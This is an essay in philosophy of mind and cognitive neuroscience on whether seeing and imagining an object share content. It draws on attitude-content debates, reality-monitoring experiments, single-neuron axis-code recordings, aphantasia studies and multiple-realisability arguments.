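Seeing and imagining would seem able to share content easily if a state's functional role, meaning its causal role in the mind, fixed only its attitude, such as belief or desire. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, among others, held that functional role fixes attitude, while something else fixes content, such as the state's causal links with things in the environment. Schwarz, in *Mental content and functional role*, doubts that attitude and content can be fixed separately in this way. A desire for coffee typically makes people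 do what they believe will get them coffee. Suppose a state played exactly this role, but its links with the environment gave it the content that horses can fly. It would not be a desire for coffee, because it would have the wrong content, and it would not be a belief, hope or desire about flying horses, because it would do nothing that such states do. Schwarz concludes that no such state exists, and that a state's role must constrain its content as well as its attitude.

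Schwarz is writing about belief and desire, not imagery, and he accepts that people can take almost any attitude to almost any content. So he gives no reason to think that states with different roles always have different contents. But if he is right, states that share a content should have some effects in common. For example, if the woman's image has the same content as her perception, either one should be able to lead her to draw a red cup with its handle on the left. If the image affected only what she did about horses, it probably would not be an image of a cup.

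Roles also leave some questions about content open. Schwarz discusses an example of Robert Stalnaker's in which Mary plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. On a distant planet exactly like ours, a woman exactly like Mary plays to annoy a man exactly like Fred. The two women have the same dispositions to behave, so their dispositions don't settle which man each has in mind. Stalnaker inferred that we can learn nothing about content from behaviour. Schwarz replies that behaviour rules out nearly all other hypotheses about what Mary wants, since they wouldn't explain why she plays the cello at that hour.

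### Contents that imagining could not have

The answers so far, apart from Bourget's, assume that seeing and visualising can share all their content, but Gregory questions this. Matthen argues that visualising has no assertoric force, so the force of a visual experience can't come from its content. Gregory points out that this holds for every visual experience only if each visual content is one that somebody could merely visualise. Images obviously share *some* content with perceptions, but it doesn't follow that they can share all of it.

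Gregory suggests that some perceptual contents are "inherently presentational", meaning that things must seem to be as the content represents them to anyone in a state with that content. The proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 is not inherently presentational, because people can suppose or deny it. To explain how perceptual contents could have this feature, Gregory draws on Gottlob Frege's idea that the content of a belief depends partly on how it picks out its object, as with Superman and Clark Kent. He proposes that the content of a perception may likewise depend partly on the scene being presented to the perceiver as actually there.

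Gregory supports this with an inference from memory. When people recall a scene, the colours in their image are usually less vivid than the colours they saw, and the image doesn't show exactly how things looked. He argues that a less vivid image also represents less because presence is an important part of vividness. If presence is built into some of the content of seeing, an image without presence must lack that part of the content.

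Forgetting is a more ordinary explanation. On Nanay's account, the detail in an image comes from memory and expectation, so images should usually represent less than the original perceptions did, and the loss should vary with how good the person's memory is. Gregory's argument would be much stronger if he could point to an image that represented less than the original perception even though the person had forgotten nothing, but such a case seems hard to identify.

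Gregory does show that his view would not have absurd results. For instance, it would make memories sketchy but not false. It would also allow information from perception to be used afterwards, because someone who has seen a particular shade of green can name it and think about it later. He also denies that *all* visual content is inherently presentational, because then a visual image could share no content with seeing, and there would be no reason to call it visual. He cannot list which parts are inherently presentational, but he offers a test for which are not. If a mere image can show things as having a certain feature, then the content that represents that feature is not inherently presentational. So if the woman can picture a cup as red and round, her seeing and picturing can share at least that content.

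### Doing without attitudes

Michelle Montague goes further and would drop attitude as a separate component of mental states. As Martinis sets out her view, a state consists of a subject and a content, and an attitude adds nothing to a full description of the content. The content of the belief that it is snowing includes that snow is actually falling now, while the content of the desire that it should snow includes that this would be good. So a belief and a desire never have exactly the same content, though we can abstract a common part from them. Seeing and picturing would also differ in content.

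Montague's reason comes from her view that a perceptual experience gets its content from what it is like to have it. If so, nothing has to connect the person with the content. Many philosophers have instead thought of contents as abstract things that exist independently of anyone's mind. On that view, a person needs some relation to a content in order to think it, and the attitude supplies the relation.

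Martinis asks her reader to look at a red ball, then close their eyes and imagine it. If there are no attitudes, the difference between the two experiences must lie in their content. Faintness can't be the difference, because the content of seeing a red ball in dim light might also include it. Perhaps the content of seeing includes that the red ball is instantiated, while the content of imagining includes that it is unreal. But then seeing the ball has the same content as believing that there is a red ball, and without attitudes nothing distinguishes the two. Montague can't say that belief uses concepts and seeing does not, because she holds that all perception involves some concepts. She might do better to say that the redness in a visual experience is a sensory kind of content that no belief has. Martinis doubts that such differences would be enough, but she doesn't pursue the question.

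Her argument from touch is more convincing. Someone who looks at a ball while rolling it in their hands is immediately aware that the roundness they see is the roundness they feel. If visual and tactile experience each determine their own kind of content, seen roundness and felt roundness are different properties, and the person would have to work out that they go together. Montague suggests that both experiences may also attribute a neutral roundness to the ball. Martinis replies that nobody seems to perceive the shape twice, and that this doesn't explain how the neutral roundness is related to the other two. It is simpler to say that sight and touch present one property in two ways.

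Part of the disagreement is about terminology. What Montague calls the common part of two contents is close to what others call their shared content, and the woman's seeing and picturing could overlap in Montague's sense too. Martinis is willing to follow Husserl in treating content and attitude as aspects of a single state that can't exist apart.

### Confusing the two

None of this explains how people tell seeing from imagining. In Perky's experiment, a hidden "magic lantern", an early slide projector, cast faint pictures on a wall. Participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images, and none of them noticed the projection. One remarked, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

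Psychologists have often taken Perky's result to show that the brain discounts input that matches what a person intends to imagine, much as it discounts the sensations that her own movements produce. Over the following century, reports of the effect became rarer and eventually reversed, so that imagining a thing made people more inclined to report that it was there. Perky's sample was small, and her result may have been a fluke. Her participants also had little reason in 1910 to suspect that anyone was projecting pictures, whereas modern participants expect things to appear on screens. Once participants know that real pictures may appear, they look out for them, which makes it hard to test anyone more than once. Kriegel adds that people might well make mistakes in such odd conditions and still know, in ordinary life, whether they are seeing or imagining.

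In 2023 researchers at University College London published an online experiment that dealt with this by asking each person only once. Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted left or right. They did this ten times, each time rating the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, the researchers made a real grating fade in without telling participants, until it was barely detectable. It had the same tilt as the imagined grating for some participants and was at right angles to it for others. The researchers then asked whether a real grating had been on the screen.

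When the real grating matched what people were imagining, 41 per cent said it was real, compared with 25 per cent when it did not match. If imagining something suppressed matching input, the match should have lowered that figure, and if seeing and imagining were quite separate, it should have made no difference. Among those whose grating matched, people who judged it real also rated their *imagery* as more vivid than those who did not, at 3.12 on average against 2.16. The two signals seem to have added up, and people seem to have been unable to separate them again.

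Participants may simply have rated the real grating when asked about their image. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment without showing any grating. They recruited until 40 usable participants had wrongly reported one, for a final sample of 339. Again, those who reported a grating rated their last image as more vivid than the others did (2.8 against 2.29).

The researchers excluded nearly a third of the 400 people in the first experiment, mostly because they were poor at telling the two gratings apart, which left 272. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. Afterwards, the participants practised on real gratings of the same faintness and answered the question about the tenth trial again. More than half changed their answers, mostly from "imagined" to "real", although the difference between the two groups stayed much the same. People's expectations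 of how a faint grating looks evidently affect their answers too.

### A threshold for reality

The researchers explain their results with a simple model. The brain adds the signal from the stimulus to the signal from imagery when both are for the same thing. If the total is above a threshold, the person takes the thing to be real. The following table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 10.

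| Situation | Stimulus signal | Matching imagery signal | Total | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a cup in daylight | 30 | 0 | 30 | Real |
| Picturing a left-tilted grating, with nothing there | 0 | 5 | 5 | Imagined |
| Picturing a left-tilted grating while a faint one appears | 6 | 5 | 11 | Real |
| Picturing a right-tilted grating while a faint left-tilted one appears | 6 | 0 | 6 | Not real |
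| Picturing a left-tilted grating extremely vividly, with nothing there | 0 | 12 | 12 | Real, wrongly |

If imagery suppressed matching input instead, the total in the third row would be 6 − 5 = 1, and the person would miss the grating. In the brain, both signals vary from moment to moment, so the model predicts only that matching imagery makes the judgement "real" more likely.

The threshold could vary. If Perky's participants thought it very unlikely that anything was on the wall, their threshold might have been 12, and a total of 11 would then have counted as imagination. This could reconcile her result with the later ones. In the online experiment, participants whose images had been more vivid on the *earlier* trials were more likely to report a grating when none was there, as expected, but they were also more likely to dismiss a real one that matched their image. A movable threshold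 may explain this too, since people who are used to vivid images perhaps set a higher threshold for calling something real. The explanation is plausible, but a threshold that can move in either direction also makes the model harder to refute.

Brain scans give it some support. The team that ran the online experiment reanalysed scans of 35 people who had rated how vividly they imagined pictures and how clearly they saw briefly flashed ones. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and in two frontal areas varied with both ratings. A classifier trained to tell strong from weak experiences of one kind was right about the other kind 52 or 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margin is small but statistically reliable.

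In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the combined signal and found it in the left and right fusiform gyri, regions of visual cortex on the underside of the brain. The strength of activity there, whether perception or imagery produced it, correlated with people's judgements of what was real, and its fluctuations predicted the trials on which they confused the two. A network of frontal areas encoded the yes-or-no judgement. Predicting confusions trial by trial is better evidence than an average difference between seeing and imagining, but it is still a correlation. A stronger test would be to raise or lower the activity experimentally and see whether people's judgements changed.

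Other researchers think that strength is not the main cue. According to Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, the brain has a dedicated signal that marks sensory activity as coming from the world. If this is right, the signal should differ between seeing and imagining even when they are equally strong. In *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) began to look for this signal in two existing sets of brain scans of people who saw and imagined objects. They used a machine-learning method to statistically align the activity patterns from the two conditions. In regions of the dorsomedial prefrontal, dorsal parietal and left ventral occipital cortex, this made the patterns more alike overall but made it no easier to tell which object the person had in mind. The difference this removed was therefore probably not about the object, and might have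 been about whether the object was real.

Ekhlasi and colleagues propose these regions as places to test the rival theories and do not claim to have decided between them. Seeing and imagining differ in vividness and in many other ways besides whether the thing is really there, so a region can distinguish them without containing a signal dedicated to marking what is real. A fair test would have to compare faint perceptions with mental images of the same strength.

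### Strength and attitude

In the third row of the table, the person represents stripes that tilt to the left. If the threshold model is roughly right and the signal is two units weaker, she may still represent left-tilting stripes, but she will take them to be imaginary. Signal strength is a property of the vehicle, so a property of the vehicle could help determine the attitude while the content stays the same. That would give defenders of causal roles the beginnings of the process missing from their account.

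This only partly supports Hume. The loudness of an imagined cannon is part of what the person imagines, and a weak signal can represent a loud noise, just as small print can spell out the word "enormous". Sartre's example therefore doesn't count against the threshold model. Neither does Byrne's spoiled picture, because a blurred photograph in good light still produces a strong signal. The model implies that a very faint picture could be mistaken for a mental image, and Perky's participants made this mistake.

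Their mistake also shows why we should not simply equate the attitude with the judgement. They took themselves to be visualising, but light from the lantern was reaching their eyes and affecting their experience, so they were arguably seeing the pictures all along. Signal strength would then explain whether people think they are seeing or imagining, but not which they are actually doing. The feeling of presence may also differ from the judgement. A participant who reasons that no picture could be on the wall may answer "imagined" even though the thing looks real to her, and the remark about what she would have thought if she hadn't known suggests that this can happen.

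The experiments also don't establish that the content stays the same. A stronger signal might carry more information, such as the exact contrast of the stripes or the sharpness of their edges. A change in strength would then change the content along with the attitude, as Bourget and Gregory would expect. The online experiment could not have shown this, because the researchers asked participants only which way the grating tilted, how vivid their image was and how sure they were of their answer.

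## Do seeing and imagining use the same brain activity?

Asking people about faint gratings can show when they confuse seeing with imagining, but not whether their brains carry the content of both in the same way. To test that, researchers record brain activity while people look at something and again while they imagine it. Until recently they nearly always used brain scans, which combine the activity of many neurons. In April 2026 a team from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, Caltech and the University of California, Berkeley published recordings from single neurons. These recordings are now the best evidence that seeing and imagining an object use the same neural code.

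### Testing a classifier on imagery

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels, each containing many neurons. Early studies found that imagining a face or a place activates the regions that respond to seeing one. Since one region can show many different patterns of activity, researchers turned to a stricter test called cross-decoding. They train a classifier on patterns across voxels to identify which of two things a person is looking at, then test it on patterns recorded while the same person imagines one of them. If its accuracy is above chance, the patterns for the two things must differ in a similar way during seeing and imagining.

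The review *Multivariate cross-classification* describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Mark Stokes and colleagues trained a classifier on brain activity from people seeing the letters X and O. The activity came from the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to the shapes of objects. The classifier could then identify which letter people were imagining. A follow-up showed that this also worked when the seen letters appeared in different parts of the visual field, so the classifier wasn't relying only on where the letters were. In *Reading the mind's eye*, Reddy, Tsuchiya and Serre ran a similar experiment with food, tools, faces and buildings. Cichy et al. (2012) used the patterns for imagined objects to predict the patterns for seen ones. They also found that seeing and imagining represent an object's location in similar ways.

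Imagery seems to preserve some fine visual properties too. *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications* (Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of visual cortex that used only position, orientation and spatial frequency (how fine the detail in a picture is). The model could pick out the artwork someone was imagining from among thousands of other images, though it did better when the person was looking at the artwork.

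Brain scans can't show that seeing and imagining use the same neurons. If half the neurons in each voxel responded only to seeing and the other half only to imagining, the voxels could show the same pattern in both conditions although no neuron took part in both. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) make this point about separate circuits in the same region in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*. They say it matters for whether imagery really uses the resources of perception or only seems to.

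### The axis code

In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (2026), Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded 714 neurons in 16 patients with epilepsy, using electrodes that surgeons had already implanted to find where the patients' seizures began. The neurons were in the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. When the patients looked at pictures, 456 of the neurons responded selectively to one of five categories: faces, plants, text, animals and other objects. About 80 per cent of these (367) fitted an axis code, which earlier work had found in monkeys.

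The description starts from AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. When AlexNet processes a picture, the activations in one of its later layers form a long list of numbers. The researchers condensed each list to 50 numbers, keeping the dimensions along which the pictures varied most. Each picture is then a point in a 50-dimensional space, and pictures that produce similar activations lie close together.

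Next, the researchers looked for the direction in this space that best predicted each neuron's response. They weighted the position of each picture by how far the neuron's response to it was above or below average, and added up the results. The sum points towards the pictures that excite the neuron and away from those that don't, and its direction is the neuron's "preferred axis". The further along this axis an object lies, the more the neuron fires. If **f** is the object's position and **u** is an arrow of length one along the preferred axis, then

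response = baseline + gain × (**u** · **f**)

where **u** · **f** is the object's projection on the axis, or how far along the axis the object lies.

The table gives a simplified example with two dimensions and invented numbers. Neuron A has the axis (0.6, 0.8), and neuron B has the axis (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to A's. Both have a baseline of 10 spikes per second and a gain of 2. A cup at (5, 0) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 on A's axis, so A fires at 10 + 2 × 3 = 16 spikes per second.

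| Object | Position | Neuron A (spikes per second) | Neuron B (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (5, 0) | 16 | 18 |
| Pot | (4, 1) | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Headphones | (1, 3) | 16 | 8 |
| Saxophone | (5, 5) | 24 | 12 |
| Aeroplane | (−5, 0) | 4 | 2 |

Neuron A fires equally for the cup and the headphones, because they differ only in a direction at right angles to its axis. But neuron B fires at clearly different rates for them, and the two neurons' responses together determine an object's position. Responses of 16 and 18 correspond to projections of 3 and 4, and 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5, 0), the cup's position. Reading an object from real neurons works the same way, with more neurons and dimensions.

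The code also predicts that a neuron will respond more strongly to pictures that lie further along its preferred axis. *How we imagine* (Wadia, 2024), the thesis from which the study grew, reports a test of this in an earlier and smaller set of recordings. The researchers found a neuron's preferred axis in the morning, generated artificial pictures that lay further along it than any of the originals, and showed them to the patient in the afternoon. One neuron, which had responded most to a T-shirt and least to a helicopter, responded even more to an artificial picture that lay beyond the T-shirt on the axis. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* also found axis coding in the human fusiform gyrus, so the evidence for the code for seen objects comes from more than one laboratory.

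### Imagining the same objects

In the thesis experiments, each patient looked at two pictures several times and then spent half a minute on a visual search puzzle. They then closed their eyes and imagined the two objects in turn, for five seconds each, switching when the experimenter told them to. For the *Science* paper, the team recorded 107 axis-tuned neurons while six patients did an imagery task, and 43 of the neurons, about 40 per cent, became active again.

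Renewed activity alone does not show that the code is the same, because a neuron might fire whenever someone imagined anything. The researchers therefore tested whether a neuron fired more for imagined objects that lay further along the axis they had found while the patient looked at pictures. In the thesis, they had chosen some pairs of objects, such as the cup and the headphones, that lay equally far along one neuron's preferred axis but far apart at right angles to it. The responses to imagined objects rose along the preferred axes and did not change systematically at right angles to them.

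In individual neurons, responses to seen and imagined objects were fairly loosely related. In the thesis data, the average correlation between a reactivated neuron's responses to the two was 0.38, and only 21 of 44 neurons had a statistically reliable correlation. But each patient imagined only six or eight objects in a session, and with so few objects, a real correlation will often not be statistically significant. The trend across all the neurons is therefore better evidence than the number that passed the test.

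The team also reconstructed the objects people were imagining. They worked back from the neurons' responses to a position in the space, as with the cup above, and picked the closest picture from a large collection. According to the Simons Foundation (2026), which helped to fund the work, even the wrong answers were close, such as a different pair of headphones, or a pot instead of a teacup. In the table's example, this could happen if both neurons fired a little less for an imagined cup, at 15 and 16 spikes per second instead of 16 and 18. These responses give the position (3.9, 0.2), which is closer to the pot than to the cup.

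How much a reconstruction shows depends on which brain responses the researchers used to fit the decoder. In the thesis, they used responses recorded during imagery, so the decoder could have worked even if imagining had its own code. In the later study, the Simons Foundation reports, they used a mapping fitted during viewing to predict which object a patient was imagining. This is cross-decoding again, but with single neurons and specific objects, and the result is much harder to explain unless viewing and imagining use similar codes.

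A pot and a teacup have similar uses as well as similar shapes, so that mistake could also come from a code for meaning. If the neurons encoded only the idea of a drinking vessel, merely thinking about a cup might activate them too, and their activity would not help to show that imagery is like seeing. Fleming and Dijkstra report that a visual code explained the activity better than a semantic one. Ueli Rutishauser, a senior author of the study, says in KIOS's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that the activity also revealed an object's size and angle, which the word "cup" does not specify. Still, AlexNet learned its features by sorting objects into kinds, so the space is probably not purely visual.

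Even so, a decoder could distinguish seen objects from imagined ones using only a small number of the neurons. Fleming and Dijkstra point out that nobody knows what the decoder relied on. It may have used how strongly the neurons responded, or which neurons were active in only one condition. The ventral temporal cortex therefore carries enough information to tell seeing from imagining, whether or not the rest of the brain uses that information to do so.

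The patients may also have been unusual. Four of the five in the thesis completed a standard questionnaire on the vividness of their imagery, and all four scored in the range for hyperphantasia, or extremely vivid imagery. The fifth was a visual artist who reported very clear images. Wadia concedes that the strong match might occur only in people with such vivid imagery. The thesis also used only grey pictures without backgrounds, so its results apply to the red cup's shape but not its colour.

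### Differences between the codes

Most of the axis-tuned neurons, 64 of 107, did not reactivate during imagery, and some neurons were active only during imagery. So it is too strong to say, as Wadia does in Caltech's announcement, that when someone imagines a thing they have seen, "your visual system is being put into the state that it was in" when they first looked at it. Fleming and Dijkstra think that the share that did reactivate, 40 per cent, is probably a lower bound on the overlap, since recordings are noisy and the result depends on the model. But the figure also depends on what counts as reactivation. In the thesis, a neuron counted as active if its average rate while the patient imagined any one object was two standard deviations above baseline, or if its responses differed reliably between objects. By this standard, about a third of all the neurons recorded across the brain were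 active during imagery, including neurons in the amygdala and the frontal lobes. Some of this activity may have reflected effort or attention more than the object.

Jesse Breedlove and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Feedback Explains Distinct Brain Activity Codes for Seen and Mental Images*, found a more systematic difference. They used fMRI to scan people who imagined and then viewed hundreds of pictures, and fitted separate models of each voxel's activity for imagining and viewing. Voxels in low-level visual areas, which handle fine detail early in visual processing, were tuned to coarser detail and responded to larger regions of space when people imagined pictures than when they saw them.

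The team had predicted this from a theory of how the brain produces mental images. When people see something, signals travel from the eyes through the low-level areas to higher ones such as the ventral temporal cortex. When they imagine it, signals travel from the higher areas to the lower ones. Higher areas are less sensitive to small changes in a picture, so they can't give the lower areas all the detail that the eyes would. On this theory, seeing and imagining should produce more similar activity in the higher areas than in the lower ones. The single-neuron results come from a higher area, so the two studies are compatible. Wadia and colleagues also take their results as evidence that the brain generates images in this top-down way.

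Breedlove and colleagues conclude that low-level areas use different codes for seen and imagined pictures. But the code might be the same, and people's mental images just blurrier than the pictures they were trying to imagine. The experimenters knew which picture each person was supposed to imagine, but not how much detail they imagined. This matters for the shared content argument because different codes could still represent the same detail, whereas a blurrier image would not have quite the same content as seeing the picture.

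Seeing and imagining also differ in which properties of an object the brain represents. Mitchell and Cusack (2016), in *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex*, compared activity while people imagined two things with activity while people saw 200 varied objects. Seeing evoked patterns related to the objects' sensory, semantic and emotional properties. During imagery, the same cortex robustly represented only the semantic and emotional properties, and how well it did so varied with the object and the person. This doesn't contradict the single-neuron evidence for a visual code, since measurements of voxels and of single neurons can reveal different things, but it is a reason not to assume that a mental image represents everything as fully as seeing does.

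### Losing one and keeping the other

Brain damage sometimes impairs either seeing or imagining without impairing the other, which suggests that the two don't use exactly the same parts of the brain. After a head injury, a patient known as C.K. could no longer recognise most objects by sight, but he could draw them from memory in detail. He later failed to recognise his own drawings. *A case study of mental imagery deficit* (Farah et al., 1988) described a patient with roughly the opposite problem, who could recognise things but had trouble forming images of them.

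These cases rule out complete overlap, but they are compatible with a shared code. C.K.'s injury could have damaged the route from the eyes to the neurons that carry the code, while sparing those neurons and the route to them from memory. Damage to the process that starts an image could explain the opposite case. A patient who had lost the neurons that carry the code but could still form normal images would be stronger evidence against a shared code. The review *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* predicts that damage to the ventral visual areas can make images of objects less vivid or less accurate, and Fleming and Dijkstra note that damage to areas that seeing and imagining share can impair both.

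People with aphantasia report no imagery, although most of them have no brain injury. According to Fleming and Dijkstra, people with aphantasia can activate similar brain areas to other people when they try to imagine something, and can do tasks that seem to rely on reactivating perceptual activity, such as remembering a picture for a few seconds. One explanation is that the usual code is active but later brain regions, perhaps in the prefrontal cortex, fail to pick it up. Another is that the code is slightly different.

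Shuai Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, found some support for the second explanation. They could decode what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex about as well as they could for other people. But cross-decoding between perception and imagery failed in the aphantasic group. So activity there varied with what these people were trying to imagine, but took a different form when they saw things. We would expect this if conscious imagery required something close to the perceptual code, though Wadia and colleagues studied a different brain area.

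The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes a preprint in which brain activity that tracked an image did not always coincide with awareness of that image. So even if a seen cup and an imagined cup had identical neural codes, that alone would not show that the two experiences are alike.

### Rats and distant places

Unlike patients, rats can't tell an experimenter what they are imagining. The Simons Foundation calls it nearly impossible to confirm what an animal is imagining, and Wadia attributes this to the difficulty of instructing an animal to form a particular image repeatedly. Chongxi Lai and colleagues (2023) found a way around part of this problem in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*.

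Researchers recorded from the hippocampus, which contains place cells, while rats ran through a virtual arena on a treadmill. They used the recordings to train a decoder to estimate a rat's location in the arena, then let the decoder's output control the arena instead of the treadmill. In one task, a rat could reach a goal only by producing the hippocampal activity for places other than its current location. In another, the rat stayed in one place in the arena and had to move an object to a goal and hold it there by activating and sustaining the hippocampal activity for the goal's location. The rats managed both tasks with goals in arbitrary places.

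We have good reasons to describe this activity as representing distant places. The researchers worked out which place each pattern indicated while they knew the rat's location, so they didn't have to guess its content afterwards. The activity indicated places where the rat was not, so the rat's own location could not explain it. The activity also changed to match the goal, and the rat got what it wanted when the activity indicated the right place. A pattern that resembled the one for the far corner only by chance would not reliably occur just when the far corner was the goal.

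The rats could use the activity for various locations, which suggests that they had not simply learned to produce whatever brain activity brought a reward. Animals can learn to control the firing of particular neurons for a reward without those neurons representing anything distant, but a rat that had learned one rewarded pattern would have to start again when the goal moved. In the first task, the rats also saw the scenery change as they "moved", which may have prompted some of the activity. The second task is better in this respect because the rat's own position in the arena stayed the same.

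The rats didn't have to report anything, and even in the human experiments, the researchers relied mostly on their own instructions, rather than on what patients said, to know which object a patient was imagining. In the rat experiment, the goal serves the same purpose as the instruction, and the rat's success in reaching it provides a check that the researchers didn't have with the patients.

But the evidence supports a rather thin content, such as *that place over there*. It doesn't show that the rat pictures how the place would look, or that it is conscious of the place. It also doesn't show which attitude the rat has to that content, because remembering the place, planning to go there and imagining being there could all use the same pattern.

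### From a shared code to shared content

A seen cup and an imagined cup can have the same kind of vehicle even if the activity differs in strength or in which neurons take part, as long as those differences don't affect the mechanisms that read shape from it. Wadia and colleagues have shown that responses vary along the same axes in both conditions, which such mechanisms could read. But they used their own decoder and haven't shown that any mechanism in the brain reads the responses that way. Caltech (2026) says the team still has to find out where the signal that triggers the reactivation comes from.

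To get from the recordings to shared content, one needs an argument like this:

1. When someone sees an object, activity along these axes represents some of its visible features.
2. When someone imagines the object, some of the same neurons respond along the same axes.
3. Activity of this kind represents the same features in imagining as it does in seeing.
4. So seeing and imagining the object share some content.

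The first premise is fairly safe, and the second is an experimental result. The argument depends mostly on the third, which recordings alone can't establish. The same letters, *g-i-f-t*, mean a present in English and poison in German. Similarly, a brain might reuse its object neurons for another job when the eyes are shut, perhaps for rehearsing names.

The reconstructions make this unlikely. When the researchers interpreted the activity during imagery as they would during seeing, they often got the object they had asked the patient to imagine, or one that looked like it, which would be a strange coincidence if the activity meant something else. But this argument still relies on what outsiders can decode from the neurons, while the third premise is about what the activity represents for the person.

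In the invented example, an experimenter could test whether the activity represents the same features in both cases by stimulating neuron A while the woman looked at the cup and again while she pictured it. If it does, both experiences should shift towards the saxophone, and so should her drawings or descriptions of the object's shape. If only the seen cup changed, that would be evidence against the third premise, even though the recordings had looked the same. If both changed as predicted, that would show that the two states share content about how a cup looks. It would not show which cup she was picturing, because these neurons would respond in the same way to a perfect replica.

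## Can physically different states carry the same content?

When the woman sees the red cup and then pictures it, some of the same neurons are active both times. Her husband's neurons are different cells from hers, but he can presumably also see the cup as red and as on the table. An octopus's brain is laid out quite differently, and an artificial neural network has no biological neurons. The more two physical states differ, the less obvious it is that they can carry the same content.

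### One mental state in many kinds of body

In the 1960s some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* that pain is instead a functional state of the whole organism. Roughly, this means that a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes. For example, injury causes pain, and pain causes crying out and attempts to get relief.

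The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out Hilary Putnam's reasoning. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If pain were one kind of brain state, all of them would have to be in that state whenever they were in pain and only then. The same would be true of any other creature that could feel pain, such as a Martian with green slime for a brain. The animals' nervous systems seem too different for this to be likely. The theory that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state was supposed to cover every mental state, so one exception would refute it.

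Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) quotes his example of monetary exchange, in which people may hand over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or sign a cheque. Physics has no single kind that covers all these exchanges. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have laws that don't reduce to laws of physics, even if every event they describe is physical.

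The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the role of content with the example of a man in the United States who sees a car accident, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. He will almost certainly dial 1 again, because he believes that there has been an accident and that 911 is the emergency number. People can learn the number and notice accidents in countless ways that may have little in common physically, so someone who described only neurons and muscles would miss the pattern.

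### Sharing a role and sharing a content

In Pylyshyn's example, physically different states must carry the same content, but in Putnam's they must only play the same role. Neither claim entails the other. People and octopuses might both feel pain and see, even if an octopus never saw things as being quite the way any person sees them. Mental states would then be multiply realisable even though the two species shared no content. Conversely, even if every kind of mental state turned out to be a single kind of brain state, "There is a red cup on the table" would still have the same content in ink as in sound, because sentences aren't mental states.

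The claims do coincide for mental states that we pick out by their content, such as the belief that there is a red cup on the table. If a person and a robot could both have that belief, physically different states could carry that content. But evidence about pain doesn't show that a person and a robot could share that belief.

States that differ only slightly may just be different ways of physically realizing the same representational vehicle. The interesting question is whether states can have the same content when no single mechanism could treat them alike.

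### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that the case for multiple realisability depends on describing mental states coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers count a person and an octopus as both "in pain", but treat any difference in wiring as a difference in brain state. If we described mental states and brains at the same level of detail, the mental and physical kinds might match. Neuroscientists who study vision in macaques to learn about human vision already treat the two brains as alike in the ways that matter.

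Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), add a test of which differences count. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Handle length does affect how a corkscrew pulls corks, but a slight difference in length is just ordinary variation among corkscrews. For multiple realisation, two things must do the same job, and the features that enable them to do it must differ by more than ordinary variation. Polger and Shapiro think few of the standard examples pass this test.

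In one test case, experimenters rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but not as well as normal ferrets. If both groups count as seeing, this looks like multiple realisation. Shapiro replies that the differences between the brains explain only the differences in how well the animals see, so the experiment doesn't show exactly the same ability in two different brains.

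Kenneth Aizawa answers that physical differences can compensate for each other. Electrical resistance, for example, rises with a wire's length and falls with its thickness, so a copper wire two metres long with a cross-section of two square millimetres has exactly the same resistance as one that is one metre long with a cross-section of one square millimetre. The same property can therefore have different physical bases even when it is described precisely. Carrie Figdor adds that brain scans often show different areas active when different people, or the same person at different times, do the same task. Her evidence makes such multiple realisation plausible in brains, though it is hard to be sure that the people scanned were doing the task in the same way.

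The objection is less damaging to the claim about content. Suppose a normal ferret represents a light as being at a precise spot on its left, while a rewired one represents it only as somewhere on its left. Both still represent that there is a light on the left, and either could be right or wrong about that. It is legitimate to describe the content this coarsely as long as we say how coarse the description is. Bechtel and Mundale could add that the two brains may also have something in common at that level of detail. The physical states would then be less different than they looked, but they would still share a content.

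### Pictures and descriptions

Differences in format might limit what content two states can share, even if differences in brain tissue don't. From the 1970s the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are picture-like, with distances in the image standing for distances in the scene. People who had memorised a map took longer to shift their attention between two places in their image if the places were further apart on the map. Pylyshyn thought images were more like descriptions, and that people took longer because they knew scanning a real map would take longer and were acting this out.

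Even if seeing were picture-like and imagining were sentence-like, they could still have the same content. A digital photograph is a list of numbers giving the colour of each dot, and someone could write the list out in words. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Back into Plato's Cave*, but observe that writing pixel values as text loses the structure that makes pictures useful. Nobody could tell at a glance that the list showed a cup. Some things that are easy to say are also hard to show in a picture, such as that there is *no* cup on the table. So format makes some contents hard to share in practice, but a description can still have the content of a picture.

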